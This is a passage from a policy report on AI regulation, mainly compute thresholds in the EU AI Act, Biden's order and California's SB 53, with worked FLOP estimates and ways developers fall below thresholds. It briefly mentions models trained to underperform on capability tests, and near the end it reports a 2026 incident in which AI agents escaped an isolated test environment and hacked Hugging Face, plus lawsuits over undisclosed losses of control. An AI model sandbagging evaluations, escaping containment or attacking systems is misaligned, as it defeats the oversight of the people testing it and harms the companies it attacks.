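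General-purpose tools make the objection harder to answer, because the developer may truthfully say that it sells its chatbot for no particular decision. Colorado excludes systems that answer people's questions in ordinary language if they have not been marketed, configured or intended by a person for consequential decisions and an acceptable use policy forbids such decisions. The words "by a person" probably keep an employer from using the exclusion when it sets up a chatbot to interview and judge applicants, since that employer plainly intends the forbidden use. The chatbot's developer is better protected. It has duties if it sells a tool for such decisions, or learns that customers are using a covered tool for them "in a manner consistent with the intended and contracted uses". Learning that customers are breaking its policy seems to create no duties for the developer. The Second Circuit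 was stricter with Thomson Reuters, treating tolerance of substantial known misuse as possible evidence of intent.

Under the EU Act, a customer that changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the developer's duties. A small firm that pasted résumés into a chatbot and asked for a ranking could therefore owe technical documentation without having access to the model's inner workings. The rule covers such uses, but regulators could enforce it only if they found out how the firm had used the chatbot.

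### Harms that come before a listed use

Even when companies describe their use of AI honestly, a use-based law can miss harm that happens before the decisions it covers. New York City's rule defines a candidate as someone who has applied for a specific position. Many recruiters use software to search profiles and choose whom to invite to apply. A person the software always passes over is not a candidate, so they receive no notice and the audit of the screening tool doesn't count them. Colorado excludes advertising, marketing and search from its consequential decisions, which spares small businesses the problem with online job postings that critics found in the Texas bill. It also means a company could stop showing a job to older people without the law applying, though discrimination law still might. The EU includes targeted job advertisements in Annex III and accepts the extra burden.

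Collecting data can also harm people before anyone uses it to make a decision. Stored health records or home addresses can leak, for example, which is one reason privacy advocates resisted regulating only how data is used.

The gap is widest for frontier models. Someone could steal an unreleased model or use one to help plan an attack, and neither act would involve a decision about a job, a loan or an apartment. Colorado's law covers a component supplier only if it designed or marketed the component for covered decisions, and it exempts a supplier that doesn't actually know where its component ended up. Lawmakers could list more uses, but these dangers come from what a model can do in the hands of people who will not report their purposes. The EU Act therefore places separate duties on developers of general-purpose models, regardless of what customers do with the models.

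## AI laws that cover models by training compute

The EU AI Act uses training compute to decide which general-purpose models have the heaviest duties. A US executive order used the same measure from October 2023 until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A developer can't avoid a rule of this kind by forbidding certain uses of its model. It has to know how many operations a training run took, which it can estimate from the model's design or the hardware used to train it.

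### Two ways to count

Compute thresholds are set in total operations (FLOP), not operations per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, an AI chip that can perform 312 trillion operations per second. Running one for a week adds up to about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP, and the developer multiplies that by the number of chips. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two methods of estimating the total and let developers choose between them.

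One method uses the design of the model. A language model learns from text divided into tokens, which are words or parts of words, by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Each token takes about six operations per parameter: two to predict the next token and four to work out how the parameter should change. Training compute is therefore about 6 × parameters × tokens. For a model with 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

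6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

This shortcut suits large models that use all their parameters on every token. For other designs, the developer has to work out the number of operations per pass through the data and multiply it by the number of passes.

The other method uses the hardware and multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, their utilization and the time in seconds. Utilization is the share of peak speed that the chips actually reach, which is well below 100 percent because they spend time waiting for data. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 chips for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, at 35 percent utilization. Each chip has a peak speed of 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second, about that of Nvidia's H100:

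100,000 × (9.9 × 10^14) × 0.35 × (7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP

This run would pass 10^23 FLOP in 48 minutes, 10^25 on the fourth day and 10^26 on the 34th. The table compares both runs, and a much smaller model from the Commission's guidelines, with the three main thresholds.

| Training run | Estimated compute | EU: general-purpose model (10^23) | EU: presumed systemic risk (10^25) | US order: reporting (10^26) |
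|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, 18 trillion tokens | 1.7 × 10^23 | Above | Below | Below |
| 405 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 3.6 × 10^25 | Above | Above | Below |
| 100,000 chips for 90 days | 2.7 × 10^26 | Above | Above | Above |

The hardware estimate depends heavily on utilization. At 50 percent, the figure the Commission uses in its examples, the 90-day run would come to 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP. It would still cross the same thresholds, so the difference matters only for models close to a threshold. The Commission accepts estimates that a developer believes are accurate to within 30 percent, as long as the developer documents its assumptions. A developer that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore have used 1.2 × 10^25, which is over the EU threshold, without breaking the counting rules. Heim and Koessler think such details are not critical, because the compute used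 for the largest runs has grown about fourfold every year.

### What counts toward the total

The longest stage of training a model has usually been pre-training, in which the model learns from a huge body of text. Developers then adjust it with further training, often called fine-tuning, to make it follow instructions or do particular tasks better.

For the 10^25 threshold, the European Commission counts nearly all compute that adds to a model's capabilities, including pre-training, fine-tuning and generating artificial training data that isn't publicly available. If a developer generates 100 examples and trains on the best 10, the compute used to generate all 100 counts. The Commission doesn't count compute spent on safety tests, failed experiments or training an older model that teaches the new one. Developers could use the last exclusion, among other gaps, to evade the threshold.

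Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute. They argue that the research linking compute to performance is about pre-training, and that many companies fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so measuring compute again each time would be impractical. They also found that fine-tuning usually used about 1 percent as much compute as pre-training, and 14 percent in the largest case they knew of apart from a small robotics model. Since those 2024 figures, developers have put much more compute into the later stages of training, so the Commission's broader count is the safer choice. However, it requires developers to keep a running total for as long as they continue to develop the model.

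### Executive Order 14110

President Biden's order on AI set reporting requirements for any model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". Developers had to tell the government about planned and ongoing training runs, how they protected the model from theft, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harmful things. The order did not require developers to protect or test their models, but Heim and Koessler expected them to do so anyway, because a developer with nothing to report would look irresponsible.

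The threshold was higher than the training compute of any model known at the time. In July 2024, nine months after the order, no developer had officially reported a model above 10^26. The order would have required nothing from the developer of the 3.6 × 10^25 run in the table. Heim and Koessler describe this as a choice to watch only models that were more advanced than existing ones and whose abilities nobody could predict well. The Secretary of Commerce was supposed to define the technical conditions and update them regularly.

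A second threshold, 10^23, covered models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the genetic code of viruses. Heim and Koessler were unsure that this threshold made sense. Data quality matters much more for a tool that predicts protein shapes than for a language model, and the evidence linking such a tool's performance to compute is thin. These tools also need about a hundredth as much compute as general-purpose models, so a threshold low enough to include them would cover many more developers.

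Because the rule was an executive order, the next president could end it without Congress, and it lasted less than fifteen months. Its compute threshold remained in use. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) reports that 10^26 operations had become a standard level for extra scrutiny by September 2024. California's SB 1047 used this threshold, and so do later state laws, some of which add a test of the developer's revenue.

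### The EU's two thresholds

The EU's AI Act itself contains the 10^25 threshold, while the 10^23 threshold appears only in the Commission's guidelines of July 2025. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them.

The lower threshold helps to decide whether a model counts as a general-purpose AI model. The Act defines such a model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, which is hard for a developer to measure. The Commission thought it impossible to list the tasks, so the guidelines generally treat a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A chess program trained with 10^24 FLOP does not qualify because it generates none of these. A program that only transcribes speech meets both conditions,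 but the Commission would still exclude it because it does a single kind of task. In unusual cases, a model below the threshold can be general-purpose because of what it can do.

The Commission chose 10^23 FLOP because the Act's preamble treats models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a lot of data, as general-purpose. The draft guidelines had used 10^22, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two versions by the law firm Orrick. The Commission raised the figure after deciding that the smallest models it had based the draft figure on were academic research projects that the Act shouldn't cover. The new threshold only loosely matches a billion parameters, even among the eight models that the Commission used to justify it. One has 3.8 billion parameters but falls below the threshold because its training used only 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Another has 600 million parameters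 but exceeds the threshold because its developer trained it on eleven times as many tokens as the first.

Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give customers the information they need to build on the model, follow a policy on copyright, and publish a summary of the training content. Developers that release a model freely under an open-source license are exempt from the documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk.

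The EU AI Act presumes that models above its higher compute threshold pose systemic risk. This risk comes from "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Article 51*, current to July 27, 2026, presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has these capabilities, a threshold that amendments in 2026 did not change. The Commission must update the figure when necessary. Developers of models above the threshold must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

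The Act applies once a developer places a model on the EU market. Under the guidelines, this includes using a model for internal processes that are essential to a service the company provides to others. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model they keep in-house is outside the Act.

These duties began on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market when the duties began must comply by August 2027.

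### Contesting the presumption

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing 10^25 FLOP or of learning that it will. Developers book the chips for a large run well in advance, so the guidelines call for them to estimate the total compute before pre-training starts. The developer of the 405-billion-parameter model would have to notify the Commission before the model existed, giving its estimate to two significant figures and explaining how it reached that number.

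A developer whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that the model, "exceptionally", does not pose systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 52* sets out the procedure, and the guidelines explain which arguments can work. The developer can show that the model doesn't match the most advanced ones, using test scores or, if training isn't finished, forecasts of them. It can't rely on safety measures, because the Commission considers a dangerous model to be dangerous even when its developer is managing the danger well. The argument becomes harder to make the further the model exceeds the threshold.

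The developer bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. If the Commission agrees with the developer, the duties end when the developer hears of the decision. The developer must notify the Commission again if the facts behind that decision change substantially.

The 10^25 FLOP threshold stays the same until the Commission changes it, but "the most advanced models" keep improving. A model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP that would have been among the best in 2024 may be well behind by the time its developer files a notification. More developers should therefore be able to rebut the presumption over time, although each has to make its own case. The presumption could still save the Commission much work, because without it the Commission would have to show that each model was among the most advanced.

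### Designating models below the line

The Commission can also designate a model that used less than 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. To do so, the Commission must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The criteria, listed in an annex to the Act, include training compute, the number of parameters, the quality and size of the training data, the model's capabilities and the number of users. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have it. A widely used model could therefore qualify even if its training used little compute.

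A designated developer can ask the Commission to reconsider after six months, but must give new reasons. The Commission must publish a list of the models that pose systemic risk, so coverage is clearer to the public than under American credit reporting law, where a company's status can remain uncertain until somebody sues.

The Commission has to notice a model before it can designate it. A developer whose model was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP doesn't have to report its compute or test results unless asked, and it has no reason to suggest that its own model deserves heavier regulation.

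### Companies that modify a model

Many companies fine-tune a model that somebody else developed, and the Act does not say when they become responsible for the result. Under the guidelines, a company becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original model.

A third of the 405-billion-parameter model's training compute is about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, equivalent to training it on another 5 trillion tokens. If the forty-person firm that scores job applicants fine-tuned this model on 100,000 résumés of 1,000 tokens each, it would use about 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP, or one fifty-thousandth of the amount that would make it a provider. The firm could still have duties under the Act's rules on hiring software, which don't depend on compute.

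Developers often don't disclose their training compute. If a company doesn't know the figure and can't estimate it, the guidelines use a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. For the 405-billion-parameter model, that would lower the limit from 5 trillion tokens to about 1.4 trillion, so a company that couldn't estimate the original model's training compute could do less modification before reaching the limit.

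A company that crosses the threshold needs to document only its own changes and the data it added. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the Act presumes that the new version does too, and the company must also notify the European Commission and manage the risk. The Commission says few modifications reach the threshold today and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

The one-third rule applies only when someone other than the original developer modifies a model. If the original developer continues to train its model, the result counts as the same model under the guidelines, however much compute the developer adds.

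### Why lawmakers chose compute

Belfield argues that governments would prefer to regulate models by what they can do, but often learn this only after training or even after release. By then someone may have stolen the model or used it to cause harm. Developers can estimate compute before training, so a government can require precautions during training.

Heim and Koessler make the same argument and add that compute tracks cost, so a compute threshold spares small developers. They estimated in 2024 that renting the chips for a training run would cost about $7 million at 10^25 FLOP and $70 million at 10^26. The real costs would be higher, because they assumed low rental prices and left out staff and earlier experiments. University groups and most startups could not have afforded this. Chips are getting cheaper, though, so a fixed threshold protects small developers less over time. *Trends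 in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028.

A developer that cuts its compute to stay under a threshold will generally end up with a less capable and less risky model, provided that it keeps the same training methods. Thresholds based on capability test scores are easier to evade, because a developer can train a model to do badly on a test while keeping the ability that the test is supposed to detect. Compute is also hard to disguise, because a cloud company that rents out the chips knows roughly how much a customer used without seeing the model or its data. A regulator has no comparable source when an employer says that a hiring score played only a small part in its decisions.

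*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom requested, treats training compute as one of many numbers that lawmakers use to decide whom a rule covers. For example, US banks with at least $250 billion in assets face extra supervision from the Federal Reserve, and some businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue are exempt from federal labor recordkeeping rules. The report calls such thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and says lawmakers should choose them based on the rule's purpose. It also says lawmakers should be able to replace both the measure and the number when technology changes.

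The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* suggests that even without a compute threshold, courts and regulators applying existing laws might use training compute as evidence of how risky an AI system is.

### Hooker's objection

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Hooker concludes that compute thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Hooker led the research lab of the AI company Cohere at the time, and Cohere has used the essay to lobby for other approaches. Cohere has an interest in the outcome because it develops models, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

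Hooker's main evidence is that small models increasingly beat large ones. Falcon 180B scored well below Meta's Llama-3 8B (the numbers in the names are billions of parameters). Cohere's Aya 23 8B easily beat BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters. On a public leaderboard, a growing number of models with more than 13 billion parameters scored worse than the best model below that size. Hooker attributes this to better data and training methods, and points out that a model can also improve after training if it uses more compute on each answer. A count of training operations captures little of the improvement from any of these sources.

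These comparisons are weaker evidence about compute than they look, because they rank models by parameters. A small model can use a lot of compute if its developer trains it on enough text, as the 600-million-parameter model in the Commission's examples shows. The large models were also older than the small ones that beat them, so the comparisons show that training methods improve over time, not that more compute fails to help a developer who uses the latest methods. None of the models compared is among those that Heim and Koessler named in July 2024 as reported or estimated to be above 10^25, so the examples don't show that the EU threshold misclassifies any model.

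Hooker argues more convincingly that lawmakers have not justified where they set the thresholds. No government explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 operations rather than another figure, and researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale. Larger models produce more toxic text and are more likely to reveal private information from their training data, but both problems already exist in models far below the thresholds. Hooker thinks governments should say which future risks justify concentrating on the largest models when the models in use today already cause harm.

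### The reply that compute is only a first filter

Heim and Koessler acknowledge that training compute is only "a very crude proxy for risk". They argue that more compute improves a model's predictions, better predictions tend to bring greater capabilities, and greater capabilities tend to bring more risk, but that each link is imperfect. They conclude that a compute threshold should decide which models get a closer look, and that tests of the model should then decide which safeguards its developer needs.

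A badly placed compute threshold does less harm if crossing it triggers only a notification, because a developer with a harmless model just loses some time. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) makes this point about registration rules, where a badly placed threshold means some companies do unnecessary paperwork. The same error would be much more serious if crossing the threshold meant that a company couldn't release its model.

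The US order fits this description, since it required only reports. The EU Act fits less well, because crossing its threshold of 10^25 operations also brings duties to reduce risks and secure the model. Heim and Koessler hoped that the Act's code of practice, which explains how developers can comply, would vary those duties according to test results. A developer can also rebut the presumption, which gives its model the kind of further assessment they recommend.

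But the reply deals mainly with models that a threshold covers unnecessarily. If a dangerous model falls below the threshold, the filter can't correct the mistake, because nobody examines the model further. If a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP could help someone build a weapon, its developer wouldn't have to notify the Commission or test the model for systemic risk. Heim and Koessler accept that some low-compute models could be dangerous and expect other laws to deal with part of the problem. The Commission could designate such a model if it found out about it. The US order could have covered one only if the Secretary of Commerce had changed the conditions.

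Hooker proposes replacing the fixed compute threshold with a percentile, which would cover, for example, the top few percent of models released each year. That would keep the number of covered models manageable. But a developer would not know before training whether its model would be covered, since that depends on what competitors release. The rule would therefore lose the advance warning that makes compute useful. Hooker also suggests an index that combines several measures of a model's performance. The index would probably follow risk more closely, but developers can calculate it only once the model exists.

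Regulators could rely less on compute if they could test models well. This was hard in 2024, according to Heim and Koessler, because small changes in a question's wording could change the result, and a test that finds no dangerous ability doesn't prove that the model lacks it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* defends compute and cost thresholds as perhaps the only workable option until government agencies can evaluate AI systems to a high standard. The Commission has had the legal power to evaluate general-purpose models itself since August 2026.

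## How compute thresholds are avoided and become outdated

Using less training compute normally produces a weaker model, so it is a poor way to escape a compute threshold. But some methods let developers get stronger models without a matching increase in training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, examined four of them: training an existing model further, enlarging it, training a new model with an existing one's help, and using more compute for each answer. Developers use these methods mainly to save money or improve their models, so a model can end up below a threshold without anyone trying to evade it.

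The main thresholds are 10^25 FLOP in the EU AI Act and 10^26 in both President Biden's revoked order and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by the think tank AEI.

### Which operations count

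Biden's order left open whether fine-tuning counted toward its threshold of 10^26 FLOP. A developer that pre-trained a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and fine-tuned it with another 2 × 10^25 would have used 1.1 × 10^26 in total, but could have reported only the first figure and stayed below the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos recommended counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15 percent of the original training compute. They chose that level because fine-tuning improved language models by a statistically significant amount, about 2 percent, once it reached 14.4 percent of the original compute. In the example it is 22 percent, so it would count.

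Later rules went further. The European Commission's guidelines count nearly all fine-tuning, however small. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a research institute, SB 53's compute total also includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Lawmakers have dealt with this gap more thoroughly than the others Pistillo and Villalobos describe.

A developer can also enlarge a trained model and continue training it instead of starting again. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this reduces the compute needed by 20 to 76 percent. With a 76 percent reduction, a model that would take 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train from scratch takes 4.8 × 10^24, less than half the EU threshold. They recommend that regulators add the reduction back when they calculate the total. The Commission's guidelines instead keep a running total of the compute used for as long as the original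 developer trains the model, without adding the reduction back.

### Models made from a stronger model

Companies often fine-tune a model that someone else developed. The EU makes a company responsible for the resulting model if its changes use more than a third of the original training compute. Under SB 1047, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, at a cost above $10 million, would have created a new covered model. The two thresholds are nearly equal for a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, but for one trained with 10^27, the EU's is about eleven times as high. SB 1047's fixed threshold would have been easier to apply because the company wouldn't have needed to know how much compute the original developer used.

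Distillation is harder to deal with. A developer trains a new model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher, and the student acquires much of the teacher's ability with less training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate the reduction at up to about tenfold. The Commission's total excludes the compute used to train an older teacher. A company with a teacher trained on 5 × 10^25 FLOP could therefore distill a student with a total of 4 × 10^24 FLOP and have none of the systemic-risk duties for the student.

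Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that regulators, when calculating a distilled model's total, allow for distillation having reduced training compute by up to a factor of ten. This would put this student model's total at as much as 4 × 10^25. The Commission's later guidelines did not adopt this recommendation. Carnegie describes SB 53's total as including pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and mentions no adjustment for a teacher model.

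The teacher's compute can reasonably be left out, because a student small enough to run on a phone can learn from the best model in the world and still be far weaker than it. If the law added the teacher's compute to the student's, it would treat the phone model as a frontier model. Multiplying by ten could also overstate a model's compute, though less severely, because ten is the most a developer could expect to save. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that their estimates come from experiments not designed to measure these savings.

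Regulators would also struggle to apply the multiplier when the teacher model belongs to another company. They might not know that the student model was distilled, since its developer has little reason to mention it. For now, the EU relies on the Commission to designate such student models individually.

### Compute spent on each answer

A trained model uses compute each time it answers a question, a process called inference. It can often give a better answer by reasoning for longer, or by making many attempts and choosing the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference compute can make up for about a hundredfold cut in training compute. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP could then match, within limits, one trained with 10^26, which is above the EU's threshold and roughly equal to California's.

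Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the EU Act, Biden's order and the UK's voluntary code, and finds that none attaches any duty to inference. SB 53's compute total also covers only training. Ansari lists two related ways that ability now arises after training. Companies give models tools and memory so that they can work as agents, and they compress large models to run on ordinary computers.

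One proposed repair is to measure both kinds of compute together. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute, and describes it as imperfect. Using the middle of Pistillo and Villalobos's range, about 316 times the usual inference compute is worth a hundredfold increase in training compute, which implies a weight of about 0.8 on inference. The model trained with 10^24 FLOP would then score:

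log10(10^24) + 0.8 × log10(316) = 24 + 2 = 26

That is the same score as a model trained with 10^26 FLOP and run normally.

The formula would be hard to enforce. A developer knows its training compute, but its customers decide how long the model works on each question, so one model would have many scores. Lawmakers could use the largest amount of inference that the developer itself offers to customers, but this wouldn't work for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run for as long as they like. Checking customers' actual use would mean monitoring individual queries, which Ansari notes raises more serious privacy problems than monitoring a training run.

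### Who checks the reported figure

Developers report their own training compute. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU, the US and the UK had no independent technical way to confirm these figures or check that a developer had disclosed every relevant training run.

The best existing evidence of a developer's compute use is the billing records of cloud companies, which show how many chips a customer rented and for how long. But each company sees only its own customers, so a developer could divide its work among several companies and none would have records of the total. No cloud company has records for a developer that owns its chips. Biden's order required cloud companies to report clusters that could perform more than 10^20 operations per second and had very fast networks. A cluster of that size would contain about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips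 and could reach 10^26 FLOP in 12 days at peak speed. The requirement ended when President Trump revoked the order.

Ansari reviews several technical checks. Software can distinguish AI training from other computing by power use and network traffic. It was 95 percent accurate across ten model designs, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. Chips could also count their own operations. The H100 already has counters, but Nvidia built them for debugging, so they would be easy to tamper with. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop secure metering, and another 4 years to get it into enough chips.

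Outside auditors could examine a developer's records sooner. SB 53's drafters removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, according to a California Assembly analysis. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing in September 2026. SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent verification organizations, and AB 1405 will bar unregistered auditors, starting in 2029, from checking companies' compliance with state law. These laws will help verify compute figures only if developers have to commission audits or choose to.

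### More models above a fixed line

If the compute used for the largest training runs keeps growing about fourfold a year, a developer whose largest run was 10^25 FLOP will reach 10^26 in about 20 months. Models would therefore soon pass a fixed threshold set above all existing ones. At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos found about 20 models above 10^25, but no known model had reached the 10^26 threshold in Biden's order. By October 2025, Carnegie reported that outside analysts put a few models above 10^26.

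*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, which in 2025 forecast 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, also projects between 45 and 148 models above 10^26 FLOP by then. The number above 10^25 would have to grow by about 70 percent a year to go from 20 to 165 in four years. The counts have risen, as the forecast predicts, but they are too old to test whether growth is that fast. They are also uncertain, because many developers don't publish their training compute, so analysts have to estimate it.

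The EU unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the Commission's enforcement powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If 165 models exceed the threshold, as forecast, each person would be responsible for between four and five. Many of those models will be old by then, and the Commission could ignore some of them, but a threshold that covers too many models no longer helps a regulator decide which to examine first.

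### Equal ability below the line

Developers also need less and less compute to reach a given level of ability. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which argues for limits on training compute, accepts that better model designs and training methods would soon make any fixed threshold outdated. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a particular ability by two thirds each year. A model that needed 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2025 would need 10^25 in 2026 and about 3 × 10^24 in 2027. The EU presumption would cover the 2025 model but not the 2027 one, although both could do the same things.

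Falling costs would also widen the inference gap. Suppose a developer makes up for a smaller training run by using 100 times as much compute on each answer. If inference became ten times cheaper every year, each answer would return to its original cost in two years.

Ansari's *Beyond Training* cites an argument that highly capable open-weight models make controls on a few cloud companies partly obsolete, because people can run the models elsewhere.

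If an open-weight model matches the previous year's most capable model through better methods or distillation, and its training compute is below the threshold, the safeguards on the older model will have protected the public from those abilities for only about a year. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, no later change in the law can recall the copies.

### How each law can change its number

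Whether to raise a threshold as training runs grow or lower it as methods improve depends on the purpose of the rule. The EU presumption is meant to identify models that match the most advanced ones, so the Commission has good reason to raise its threshold as those models use more training compute. Ansari's hardware paper reports a proposal by Erben and colleagues to raise it to 10^26 and review it periodically. A lawmaker who worries that a model could help someone build a weapon should care about that ability, which takes less and less compute to reach. Raising the threshold would leave more such models uncovered.

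| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Who can change it | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | European Commission, by delegated act | Unchanged as of July 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Secretary of Commerce | Initial figure still applied at the end of 2024; order revoked in January 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | 10^26 | A state agency, from 2027 | Vetoed |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology | Advice starts in 2027 |

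The Commission can change the threshold quickly through a delegated act, without putting a new law through the European Parliament. But Ansari points out that the AI Act has no formula for adjusting the threshold automatically, so it stays the same until officials decide to change it.

An earlier version of California's SB 53 included a similar power, letting the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, according to the Assembly analysis. To meet opponents' concerns, legislators replaced that power with an annual report. From January 1, 2027, the Department of Technology must recommend "whether and how to update" the law's definitions, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025). This gives developers more stability, since the definitions change only if the Legislature passes a new law, but it is slower,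 and legislators can ignore the advice.

*California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, describes the Department of Technology's reports as a safeguard against SB 53 gradually covering more developers than legislators intended. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* similarly argues that the law's value depends partly on whether California keeps its definition of "frontier" up to date. Both mainly address the risk that the threshold will cover too many companies. The department could also recommend covering models that reach the same abilities with less compute, which would broaden the law.

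An early draft of SB 1047 was meant to keep the threshold from becoming outdated by covering any model trained with enough compute that a developer could reasonably expect it to perform at least as well as a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP in 2024. The level of ability covered would have stayed constant as the compute needed to reach it fell. But developers would have had to predict benchmark scores before training, and so would have lost much of the certainty that makes compute thresholds attractive. The drafters replaced the comparison with the 10^26 FLOP figure.

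Lawmakers could instead tie the threshold to the largest training run so far. The 2025 forecast found that a threshold set at one tenth of the largest run would cover about 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, so regulators' workload would stay roughly constant. But developers would have to know the size of the largest run, which the company that trained the model might keep secret. As the largest runs grew, the rule would also stop covering models with abilities that were dangerous in 2026, even if those abilities were still dangerous.

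### Enforcement in Europe

The Commission's AI Office gained its powers over general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. On August 24 it sent developers its first formal requests for information, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026). Developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their heavier duties. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such developers, thinks the AI Office now expects companies to have checked whether they meet the criteria for general-purpose models and systemic risk.

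The AI Office has also set up a complaint form, a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build on others' models. Whistleblowers could be especially useful for enforcing a compute threshold, because employees may know about training runs that their company left out of its total.

An incident in July showed how much the Commission depended on developers for information. AI agents running on models that OpenAI was testing broke out of an isolated environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of this from a company blog post. He urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

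### Enforcement in the American states

SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026, but it did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California officials said the attack didn't meet the law's reporting threshold. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Pho that Newsom should have signed the earlier bill.

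The compute threshold was probably not the obstacle, because SB 53 covers a company as soon as it has "initiated the training" of a model above 10^26 FLOP, even if the model is unfinished. The gap was in the duties the law places on covered developers. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to extend the law to models in training or evaluation. Developers would then have to monitor such models for conduct that could bypass another company's security and expose its confidential information.

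California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, used older laws instead when he sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, after subpoenaing it in September. The heading of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute, not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment while assuring the public that it kept them under control. OpenAI had told investigators of more than 80 losses of control but publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The state wants court orders, any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 from each defendant for every violation of the Unfair Competition Law.

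An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit seems to single the company out over a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has ruled on the state's allegations.

Four nonprofit groups had already sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX that month under the Unfair Competition Law (Platkin LLP, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). The groups cite several incidents in which AI agents acted without human control, including a false report to the Philadelphia police.

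Neither the Unfair Competition Law nor the nuisance statute has a compute threshold, so nobody has to prove how many operations went into a model. A small developer whose agents attacked another company could face the same claims. But these laws don't specify in advance what a developer must do, and the suits over the July attack followed about four months later. A compute threshold is supposed to impose precautions before an accident, and these cases won't show whether California set its threshold correctly.

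## Tests based on company size, and laws that combine tests

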